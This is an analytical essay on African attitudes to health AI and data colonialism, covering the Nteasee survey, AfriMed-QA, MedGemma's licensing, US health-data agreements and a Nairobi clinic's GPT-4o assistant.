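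A Nigerian doctor described a different mechanism, in which doctors learned ways of practising from colonial-era teachers and passed them on, and these habits now affect how patients are treated and what goes into their records. Neither paper investigates this mechanism, which would link colonial rule to a biased model without depending on poverty, as Táíwò's test requires.

### The experts who did not

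The dissenters gave different reasons. An Ethiopian public health researcher pointed out that Ethiopia had never been a colony, and didn't think other countries' colonial history would harm the use of AI. A Ghanaian machine-learning specialist blamed leadership and corruption for depleting the country's resources. A Kenyan clinical officer thought that Africans would associate AI with colonial injustice only if its launch went badly.

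Two more found the question too broad. A Kenyan machine-learning specialist said colonialism had worked very differently from country to country, and the Nigerian doctor said that even Nigerians don't agree about its effects.

Asiedu and colleagues suggest that people from countries without a colonial past may be less likely to blame colonialism for today's problems. This is plausible, but they support it by quoting only one Ethiopian, and all five countries in the survey were once under colonial rule.

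### What the general population sample said

GutCheck asked the 672 respondents, "Do you see any connection between AI and colonialism?" About 55% saw no connection, 36% saw "somewhat of a connection" and 9% saw a definite one. South Africans were the most likely to see at least some connection, at 61%.

Two questions later, 66% said that AI was likely or extremely likely to empower high-income countries at the expense of sub-Saharan Africa. Since 55% had seen no connection with colonialism, at least a fifth of the sample must have given both answers. A scholar of coloniality might say that these respondents have noticed a colonial pattern without naming it. Táíwò could answer that they have described an unequal market well without the word "colonialism". Nobody asked the respondents why they expected rich countries to gain, so the survey can't settle this.

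Of the respondents, 72% also thought AI was likely to be a force for health empowerment in their country, so more than a third must have expected both this benefit and a gain for rich countries at Africa's expense. Between 74% and 78% would probably trust a diagnosis or other health intervention that used AI or machine learning. But 47% were at least moderately concerned about the use of AI in health.

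The experts may be right to worry even though trust is high. In one exercise, respondents read a real chatbot's reply to a user who reported three days of headache, fever, night sweats and vomiting. The chatbot advised seeing a doctor and suggested infections such as flu, strep throat or pneumonia, as well as food poisoning, a drug side effect, autoimmune disease and cancer. It didn't mention malaria, an obvious possibility in most of the five countries, even when the user added that they lived in a village in the respondent's own country. Yet 61% of respondents rated the first reply as completely accurate, and 79% believed it included their diagnosis. Asiedu and colleagues note that these ratings measure perception, not accuracy, but they don't comment on the omission of malaria.

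One result in *Nteasee* doesn't follow from the question asked. Respondents said how likely they were to use an imaginary health tool called Kasa, and then whether learning that it was less accurate for certain groups would change their answer. *Nteasee* counts the 33% who said no as people who would still use the tool, but they could include people who had rejected it from the start.

### How wide the gap is

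Asiedu and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the assumption that the public shares experts' ideas about data colonialism. The apparent size of the disagreement depends on how the middle answer is treated.

| Answer about colonialism | Experts (28) | General population sample (672) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 57% | 9% |
| Maybe | 7% | 36% |
| No | 36% | 55% |
| Yes or maybe | 64% | 45% |

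The gap is 48 percentage points if only "yes" answers are counted, and 19 if "maybe" answers are included. There is a good case for including them, because the survey's middle option read in full, "Maybe, there is somewhat of a connection". Someone who thought colonialism had some effect could reasonably choose that option, whereas an expert with the same opinion would probably just have said yes.

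The two groups also answered different questions. Interviewers asked the experts how colonial history affects health AI in former colonies. The survey asked the public about any connection between AI and colonialism, without mentioning health, history or Africa, and without the introduction that the experts heard. Asiedu and colleagues also suggest that long interviews draw out more considered answers than surveys, and that experts already know the debate about decolonising global health. They propose interviewing some of the public too, which would help if the interviewers used the same wording for both groups. Experts are probably more inclined to see a link, but the present evidence doesn't show how much more.

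### Which factors each group expected to matter

The 57 experts who filled in the questionnaire rated how likely each axis of disparity was to make a health tool perform differently for different groups of people in Africa. Their top five were literacy and education, national income level, language, rural or urban location, and race. Colonial history was not in the top five, even though the experts knew the study was about AI and health equity. Depending on the axis, between 52% and 90% of the experts called an effect very or extremely likely, and none called it unlikely. Because they rejected none of the axes, their ratings are better evidence of how the axes rank than of whether each belongs on the list.

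The general population sample rated how a tool would perform for them personally. Most expected no difference, and only 18% to 36% expected better or worse performance on any given axis. Colonial history was the axis on which people most often expected worse performance, which seems odd since most of the sample saw no connection between AI and colonialism.

This is partly because an item can top a ranking when only a minority choose it. The screening probably contributed too, because it excluded people who can't read, the group most likely to say that education would count against them. Educated respondents more often expected their literacy to make a tool work better for them. Colonial history, by contrast, is a disadvantage that a graduate in Lagos shares with everyone else in the country. Respondents had also answered the question about colonialism shortly before, so the subject may have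 been on their minds.

The ranking therefore only weakly supports using colonial history as a fairness attribute. If the sample had included more rural people and people with little schooling, another axis could easily have come first.

### The HealthMax test

The survey ended with a randomised experiment, the strongest part of the design. Each respondent read that the chatbot's maker, HealthMax, wanted to improve it using data from people in their country. 335 respondents read about HealthMax International, based in the United States, and the other 337 read about HealthMax Afrique, based in their own country.

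Both versions had the same terms. HealthMax would make the data public but keep some ownership rights, and it might make money from the data, including by passing it to third parties such as health insurers. Respondents then rated the project on eight points, four of them negative: data colonialism, privacy, exploitation and other bad outcomes.

Both versions got favourable ratings overall, and the local label raised the positive ratings by about 5% on average. Among the negative ratings, privacy differed most, with 56% of participants having high or very high concerns about the international company and 46% about the local one. Ratings for colonialism, exploitation and other bad outcomes did not differ significantly.

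Chance would rarely produce a ten-point gap in a sample this size. Based on the published percentages, the true difference is probably between about 2 and 18 points. Because there were eight ratings to compare, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would leave the gap just short of statistical significance. The international group also happened to include more South Africans (22% against 16%), though that could hardly explain most of the gap.

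The lack of a difference on colonialism is harder to interpret. With groups of this size, a test would miss a true difference of five points about three times in four. Also, nobody defined "data colonialism" for the respondents, so some may have been guessing.

More importantly, the experiment changed only the company's name and location. People apparently judge the same deal only a little differently when a local company offers it. Both companies kept rights over the data and could sell it on, so the experiment can't show whether people mind data extraction. Respondents may have seen no colonialism in either project, or the same amount in both. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third version with better terms, such as local ownership or a share of the income.

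The experiment also doesn't test mistrust of former colonisers, since the United States never ruled any of the five countries. A British company would have been a better choice for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and a Belgian one for Rwanda. The survey's other trust questions didn't specify who had made the AI. So the advice to expect mistrust of tools from former colonial powers still depends on what the experts said.

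### Clinicians and an American tool

The clinicians among the experts also considered a more practical case, in which they imagined diagnosing patients with American software that reads radiology images and past health records. The software performs excellently but has three limitations: it needs historical records to work best, its developers used images from a different device, and it performs worse for African Americans.

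Most would use it cautiously, either after evaluating it for their own patients or only for general cases. A doctor in Mauritius said that all the software and devices there came from the United States or Europe anyway, and that their output was "indicative only". A Ghanaian doctor would use the tool only for routine cases, where a wrong diagnosis would do less harm. These clinicians are already used to depending on foreign technology and have ways of working around it.

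Nine clinicians said the poor results for African Americans would affect their decision most, generally because they thought their own patients were demographically and genetically similar. Four chose the need for past records, since many hospitals still keep them on paper. The clinicians were least concerned about the different device.

They may have ranked the two limitations in the wrong order. African Americans can be a poor proxy for African patients, as when an African American genetic score failed in Uganda. As for the device, Asiedu and colleagues had themselves written that models from rich countries generalise poorly in Africa because the quality of imaging equipment varies there. A hospital would do better to test the tool on its own scans than to infer its accuracy from either limitation.

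### More recent studies

AI has changed a great deal since November 2023, and attitudes may have changed with it. Two studies published in August 2026 offer some comparison, although neither repeats the survey.

Mamven, Oleribe and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence awareness, usage, and readiness among fellows*, surveyed 143 senior doctors of the West African College of Physicians between October 2024 and January 2025. The survey was about medical education, which limits the comparison. About 98% of the doctors thought AI could improve medical education, but 99% wanted it to supplement human teachers, not replace them. They worried about privacy (45%) and biased algorithms (39%). Like the clinicians in the expert interviews, these doctors were both keen on AI and wary of it. Only 23% had attended any AI training.

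King, Oseku and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, gathered the views of 59 health workers, AI specialists, policymakers and community representatives on maternal, sexual and reproductive health in sub-Saharan Africa. They held interviews, group discussions and workshops between 2022 and 2025. Much like Asiedu's experts, participants stressed trust, language and designing tools with the people who will use them.

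But King and colleagues also found a widespread lack of awareness of AI among health workers and the general community. The 2023 survey was unlikely to find this because it excluded anyone who had never heard of AI. Before a discussion with seven members of a Ugandan community advisory board, King and colleagues gave a 45-minute presentation on what AI was. Partway through the study, they noticed that their participants were much like themselves in age, education and exposure to AI, so they made sure to include younger people in later sessions.

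## Who owns and benefits from African health data and AI tools in practice

*Nteasee* ends with a call to action that comes closer to questions of ownership than the 2024 recommendations did. Asiedu and colleagues ask AI practitioners, policymakers and researchers to do five things:

- carry out more participatory research, in which local people help to define the problem and design the tool
- fund local data centres and computing, since health data are sensitive
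- build the capacity to make datasets and tools at home
- follow a list of data practices that the experts supplied
- teach people about AI's opportunities and about the kinds of unfairness that matter locally

The five points come without cost estimates or a proposal for who should pay. They also leave a tension in the interviews unresolved. One public health researcher wanted Africans to store their data in Africa and build their own algorithms from it, while a head of engineering in South Africa wanted people to publish more data for everyone to use. A country can do some of each, but companies like Google can also download any dataset that is open to everyone.

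The experts listed good and bad data practices in a questionnaire before their interviews. Most of the items pair off:

| Good practice | Bad practice |
|---|---|
| Work with local researchers and organisations | Involve local researchers as tokens, or leave out local specialists |
| Tell communities why the data are needed and how they will be used | Give people little information about the use of their data |
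| Get informed consent and follow the country's rules | Take data without proper consent, or by coercion |
| Pay people appropriately | Exploit or underpay the people who label data |
| Sample widely across and within countries | Rely on biased data from hospitals or the internet |
| Make sure local people benefit | Build models that are unavailable where the data came from |

The experts also wanted better data collection tools, good security and attention to cultural differences, and they warned against relying too much on community health workers. Their recommendations are sensible criteria for judging real projects. They cover whether people can use the finished model, but not who owns it or who can take it away.

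### AfriMed-QA

Asiedu helped to organise a dataset that can be checked against this list. Developers often test medical chatbots on MedQA, a set of questions from American licensing exams. In Georgia Tech's *New Dataset Makes Health Chatbots Like Google's MedGemma More Mindful*, Tobi Olatunji, a doctor who trained in Nigeria and now runs the language-technology company Intron, says that chatbots built around American medicine can recommend treatments that few Africans could get or afford. He adds that the chatbots his team tried gave too little weight to sickle-cell disease, which is less common in the United States.

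*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) presents an alternative, a dataset of 15,275 English questions gathered from 621 contributors and over 60 medical schools in 16 countries. About 4,000 are multiple-choice, 1,200 need a short written answer, and the other 10,000 are the sort a patient might ask. To collect the patient questions, the team described an imaginary case, such as a roommate with stomach pain, and asked people what they would ask a doctor, so nobody had to reveal an illness of their own. The dataset contains no patient records.

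The project does well on most of the experts' list. Only four of the paper's 26 authors give Google as an affiliation, so the African partners were not tokens. Contributors signed consent forms and data use agreements, and earned $5 to $100 an hour depending on their expertise and the task's difficulty. The sampling is weaker, since more than 60% of the expert multiple-choice questions came from West Africa and, according to Asiedu (2025) in *AfriMed-QA*, over half came from Nigeria alone.

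The dataset is also limited to English. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* says the dataset fills a critical gap, but points out that frontline care in poorer countries often falls to community health workers who have narrow training and work in other languages. Exam questions for doctors don't test much of that work. Asiedu writes that the consortium behind the dataset, led by Stephen Moore at the University of Cape Coast in Ghana, is now working on other official and African languages, and on images and sound.

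Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 language models on the questions. Accuracy on the expert multiple-choice set ranged from 17% for Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, to 79% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters mostly scored between 40% and 60%, which is a problem for clinics that want to run a small model on their own hardware. GPT-4o scored about 9 points lower than on MedQA, and Gemma-2B about 15 points lower.

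The researchers suggest that this drop may reflect bias in the training data. The two exams could also differ in difficulty, and models may have seen MedQA's questions before. Models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that didn't, a result that the researchers call counter-intuitive and that fits the bias explanation poorly. But most of the questions that named places came from trainees, so they may have been easier.

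### From AfriMed-QA to MedGemma

Google used AfriMed-QA to train and test MedGemma, a family of medical models it released in May 2025. Asiedu told Georgia Tech that MedGemma "leverages AfriMed-QA and improves performance in African contexts". The published figures only weakly support the claim of improved performance in African contexts.

*MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,003 training examples from AfriMed-QA, about 0.5% of the medical questions in the training set, excluding 200,000 synthetic ones. An Indian entrance exam supplied 182,806. The test used 25 African questions. The larger text-only MedGemma got 21 right, against 18 for the general model from which Google built it, and the small version got 13, against 12 for its general counterpart. A later version of the large model, which also reads images, got 18, the same as the general model,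 according to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*.

The improvement therefore amounts to at most three questions. The test had only 25, which is strangely few for a dataset with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions. Even if the two models disagreed on only those three, all three would favor the same model by chance one time in four. Google also added the African questions along with hundreds of thousands of others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the African ones.

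Images matter more to Asiedu's original argument, and African data is harder to find among the model's images. The public image collections named in the model card come from places such as Boston, Brazil, the Netherlands and China. Sellergren and colleagues tested skin diagnosis on 1,996 patients in the United States, so a Ugandan clinic that had seen First Derm's app fail on fungal infections would learn little from the score.

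### Who owns the questions and who can use the model

The model card credits AfriMed-QA to Intron, Georgia Tech and three African-led research groups: SisonkeBiotik, BioRAMP and Masakhane. The AfriMed-QA website, *The Largest Study on LLMs in African Healthcare*, offers the data free for non-commercial use, and companies can request a commercial licence. The consortium therefore appears to have kept control of the rights. Contributors were paid by the hour, so they would need a separate arrangement to receive a share of any licence income.

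The public licence also requires anyone who shares an adapted version to do so on the same terms. MedGemma's terms are different and allow commercial use. Whether Google needed a separate licence depends partly on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, and copyright lawyers disagree about that. The consortium could help future projects by publishing whatever it agreed with Google, since other African data owners will face the same negotiation with less inside help.

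MedGemma passes the experts' test of availability because anyone can download it after accepting Google's conditions. Google Research's *MedGemma* reports that the first models run on a single graphics processor and that the smallest can run on mobile hardware. On 3 December 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced a successor that developers can also use on servers or offline devices. A hospital with a poor internet connection could keep such a model running without sending any patient's record abroad.

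Legally, the hospital is less independent. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which govern the first MedGemma models, let people use, modify and share them. Google claims no ownership of the models' output. But it may restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It may also end the agreement if it reasonably decides that the user's activities may lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. The user must then delete every copy, including versions they have adapted. Any dispute goes to a court in Santa Clara County, California.

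Suppose a Ghanaian hospital spent two years adapting MedGemma to its own scans, and Ghana's regulator then began to ask who had manufactured the tool. Under MedGemma's terms, Google could require the hospital to delete its adapted model, even if the hospital had done nothing wrong. Google understandably doesn't want liability for medical devices it didn't design, but the clause still makes the hospital dependent on Google in a way that measuring the tool's accuracy would not reveal.

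### The ideathon

In 2025 Google also sponsored a competition for African developers, with three African data science communities as partners. Asiedu and Remy report in *Spotlight on innovation* (2025) that it drew over 30 entries. The organisers launched it at the Deep Learning Indaba in Kigali, gave selected teams mentoring and Google Cloud credits, and judged entries on innovation, feasibility, relevance and creative use of Google's AI tools.

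The winner, Dawa Health, built a cervical screening tool for midwives. A midwife sends an image of the cervix by WhatsApp, a classifier built on a Google model checks it for signs of cancer or precancer, and Google's Gemini adds advice based on World Health Organization and Zambian protocols. Other teams built a maternal health call centre in Swahili and an offline assistant that assesses pregnancy risk in English and Yoruba. The teams are local and chose local problems, in line with the call to action.

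Asiedu and Remy write that Dawa Health is piloting its tool and planned to reach 50,000 patients in 2026. They present this as a demonstration of real-world impact, but a plan can't demonstrate impact. Useful evidence would be how many cancers the tool finds and misses among the women it screens.

The competition also taught developers to build on one company's products. This dependence matters more for tools that need Gemini or Google's cloud to answer each query than for the offline assistant, because Google could change the price of those services at any time. Mohamed and colleagues had named the Indaba as a community that could contest what developers do. It can still do so while Google sponsors a competition there, but criticizing a sponsor usually takes more courage.

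### Google's double role

Google funded the interviews in *Nteasee*, and it builds the kind of foreign technology that many of the interviewees said Africans distrust. Asiedu and colleagues disclose the funding and say that every author is or was a Google employee and may own Google stock. They add that three of the ten are of African origin and that two had left Google by the time of publication.

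Disclosure lets readers look for places where the company's interest might have influenced the paper. One possible example is the conclusion that the public accepts AI tools developed abroad more readily than experts do, which is convenient for a company that develops such tools. As the HealthMax experiment shows, the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the wording suggests. Another possible example is the call to action. Its recommendations include local data centres and local skills, which would cost governments and funders money, but none would require technology companies to give up rights over models or data.

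The interviews may also have been biased. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and held the interviews on Google's video service, so some experts probably guessed that Google was involved. A developer hoping for a Google grant might have softened a complaint. If so, the study understates the experts' mistrust, which would also favour Google.

There is still a good case for doing this work inside Google. An outside academic who publishes a list of missing data has to wait for a company to read it, whereas questions from a consortium Asiedu helped set up went into a Google medical model within about six months of the paper's first appearance. She and her coauthors also published the remarks about colonial control and data exploitation, which a company interested only in its reputation would have cut. The AfriMed-QA paper reported that a Google model came last of the 30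 models.

A weakness of research done inside Google is that the company decides which findings to act on. Adding a thousand questions to a training set costs it almost nothing. A better test of its willingness to act would be a recommendation that requires the company to give something up, such as a promise that African hospitals may keep the models they have adapted even if Google ends its agreement with them. Independent researchers with a different funder should also repeat the parts of the survey that bear on Google's business.

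### The American health agreements

AfriMed-QA avoided patient data. Governments are less free to withhold such data when a donor asks for it. Human Rights Watch's *US: Global Health Aid Tied to Harmful Conditions* (2026) assesses seven agreements that the United States signed in late 2025 with Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. It concludes that they make health aid conditional on broad access to disease surveillance data, and on rights to pathogen samples and data for drug development. The report doesn't mention training AI, but the agreements set the terms on which health data leave a country, whatever the recipient then does with them.

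The agreements are hard to judge because of the secrecy around them. Human Rights Watch says the United States has reportedly signed 31 such agreements without disclosing their details. The State Department posted five of the seven texts in March 2026 but removed them within days, and the other two became public only through leaks. This secrecy fails the requirement on the experts' list to tell people how their data will be used.

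Coercion is harder to establish, but the circumstances suggest it. The US government closed its aid agency, USAID, in early 2025, cutting over $800 million in health aid to these seven countries, and then offered new money with conditions attached. Zimbabwe walked out of its negotiations, and a government spokesman said that aid should not become "a vehicle for strategic extraction". Refusal was therefore possible, but a government with many people on HIV treatment might reasonably think it too risky.

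Kenya could also benefit from its health agreement with the United States. Under the framework signed on 4 December 2025, the United States will pay $1.6 billion over five years directly to Kenyan government health institutions instead of to charities, and Kenya will itself employ more than 13,000 American-supported health workers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya, U.S. Sign Major Pact to Boost Disease Surveillance* (2026). Kenya also promised to raise its own health spending by 109 billion shillings, about $840 million, according to Kamau's *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect* (2026). If both countries keep these commitments, Kenya could become less dependent on foreign charities.

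The High Court blocked the framework on 19 December 2025 over constitutional concerns. The Court of Appeal lifted the block in May 2026, the two governments launched the programme in June, and the appeal judges gave their full reasons in October (allAfrica, *Kenya: Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal*, 2026). The government had argued that stopping the programme would threaten services for about 1.4 million Kenyans and could lead to drug-resistant HIV and tuberculosis. The judges agreed that some patients might die if it stopped, and let it go ahead while the case continues, without deciding whether it is lawful. The activist Okiya Omtatah still argues that it violates the constitution, partly because of privacy and Parliament's role in approving such agreements.

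That reasoning is humane and probably right, but it also shows how dependence limits Kenya's courts, which could not safely suspend a foreign agreement long enough to determine whether it was legal. By the time they rule, a lot of data may have left the country, and a court can't easily order its return.

The US envoy Carla Benini defended the Kenya health data deal in late November 2026, while the privacy case was still before the courts, by saying that the patient data are anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). Anonymising records protects patients, though someone with other information can sometimes identify them. It doesn't address the complaint that Kenyan data and samples might lead to a drug that Kenyans can't afford.

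Colonial history explains these agreements less well than one might expect. Asiedu's 2023 paper does not count Ethiopia and Liberia as former colonies, yet both signed. All seven signatories clearly need American money. A country's colonial history is therefore a poor guide to whether it will face these terms, and its reliance on aid is a better one. This would hold even if, as a scholar of coloniality could argue, colonial patterns of power now reach countries that Europeans never ruled.

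### An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics

The clearest case for accepting some dependence comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda's assistant, AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's work during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians who had the assistant reportedly made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't.

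These are relative figures. If clinicians without the tool got the diagnosis wrong in 25 visits out of 100 (an invented number), those with it would get it wrong in 21. That is a large benefit for software that needs no new doctors or scanners. But fewer wrong diagnoses don't necessarily mean healthier patients, since many people recover from minor illnesses despite a wrong diagnosis, and others can't afford the right treatment. OpenAI also took part in the study of its own model, so an independent trial that tracked patients' health would be more convincing.

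Before adopting the assistant in the study, Penda had built reminders into its electronic records, using decision trees for some common conditions. The reminders were very effective at getting clinicians to follow particular national guidelines, but they covered too few situations, and serious gaps remained in how clinicians took histories, made diagnoses and managed patients. Penda then tried an earlier assistant based on a language model. A local organisation thus identified the problem, tried its own solution and turned to a foreign model where that solution fell short. Táíwò would recognise this as Africans adopting foreign technology for their own reasons.

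Penda still depends on OpenAI, which, like any supplier, could raise its prices or withdraw its service. OpenAI will also almost certainly replace the model with one that behaves differently, because companies retire old models and GPT-4o is already far behind the best. Each replacement needs fresh testing on Kenyan patients. Using a model that runs on the supplier's computers also means sending clinical information outside the clinic, which raises the same questions about consent and storage as the American agreements.

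Even so, losing the assistant would do limited harm. If OpenAI withdrew it, Penda's clinicians could go back to working as they did before, with the old reminders as a partial substitute, provided they had kept up their own skills. Patients would lose the improvement in care but would have benefited until then. An HIV patient whose drugs stop arriving is much worse off. Refusing the assistant to avoid dependence would mean accepting the extra errors now because they might return later.

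Penda could reduce the risk further by keeping a downloadable model as a backup. On the 25 African questions in the MedGemma tests, the larger text-only MedGemma got 21 right, the same score as two of the leading commercial models of 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But 25 questions are far too few for choosing a medical tool. Penda could build a better test from its own past visits, with patients' consent and proper safeguards. Doctors would settle the right diagnosis for a few thousand visits, and Penda would keep that set private and run every candidate model on it before switching.
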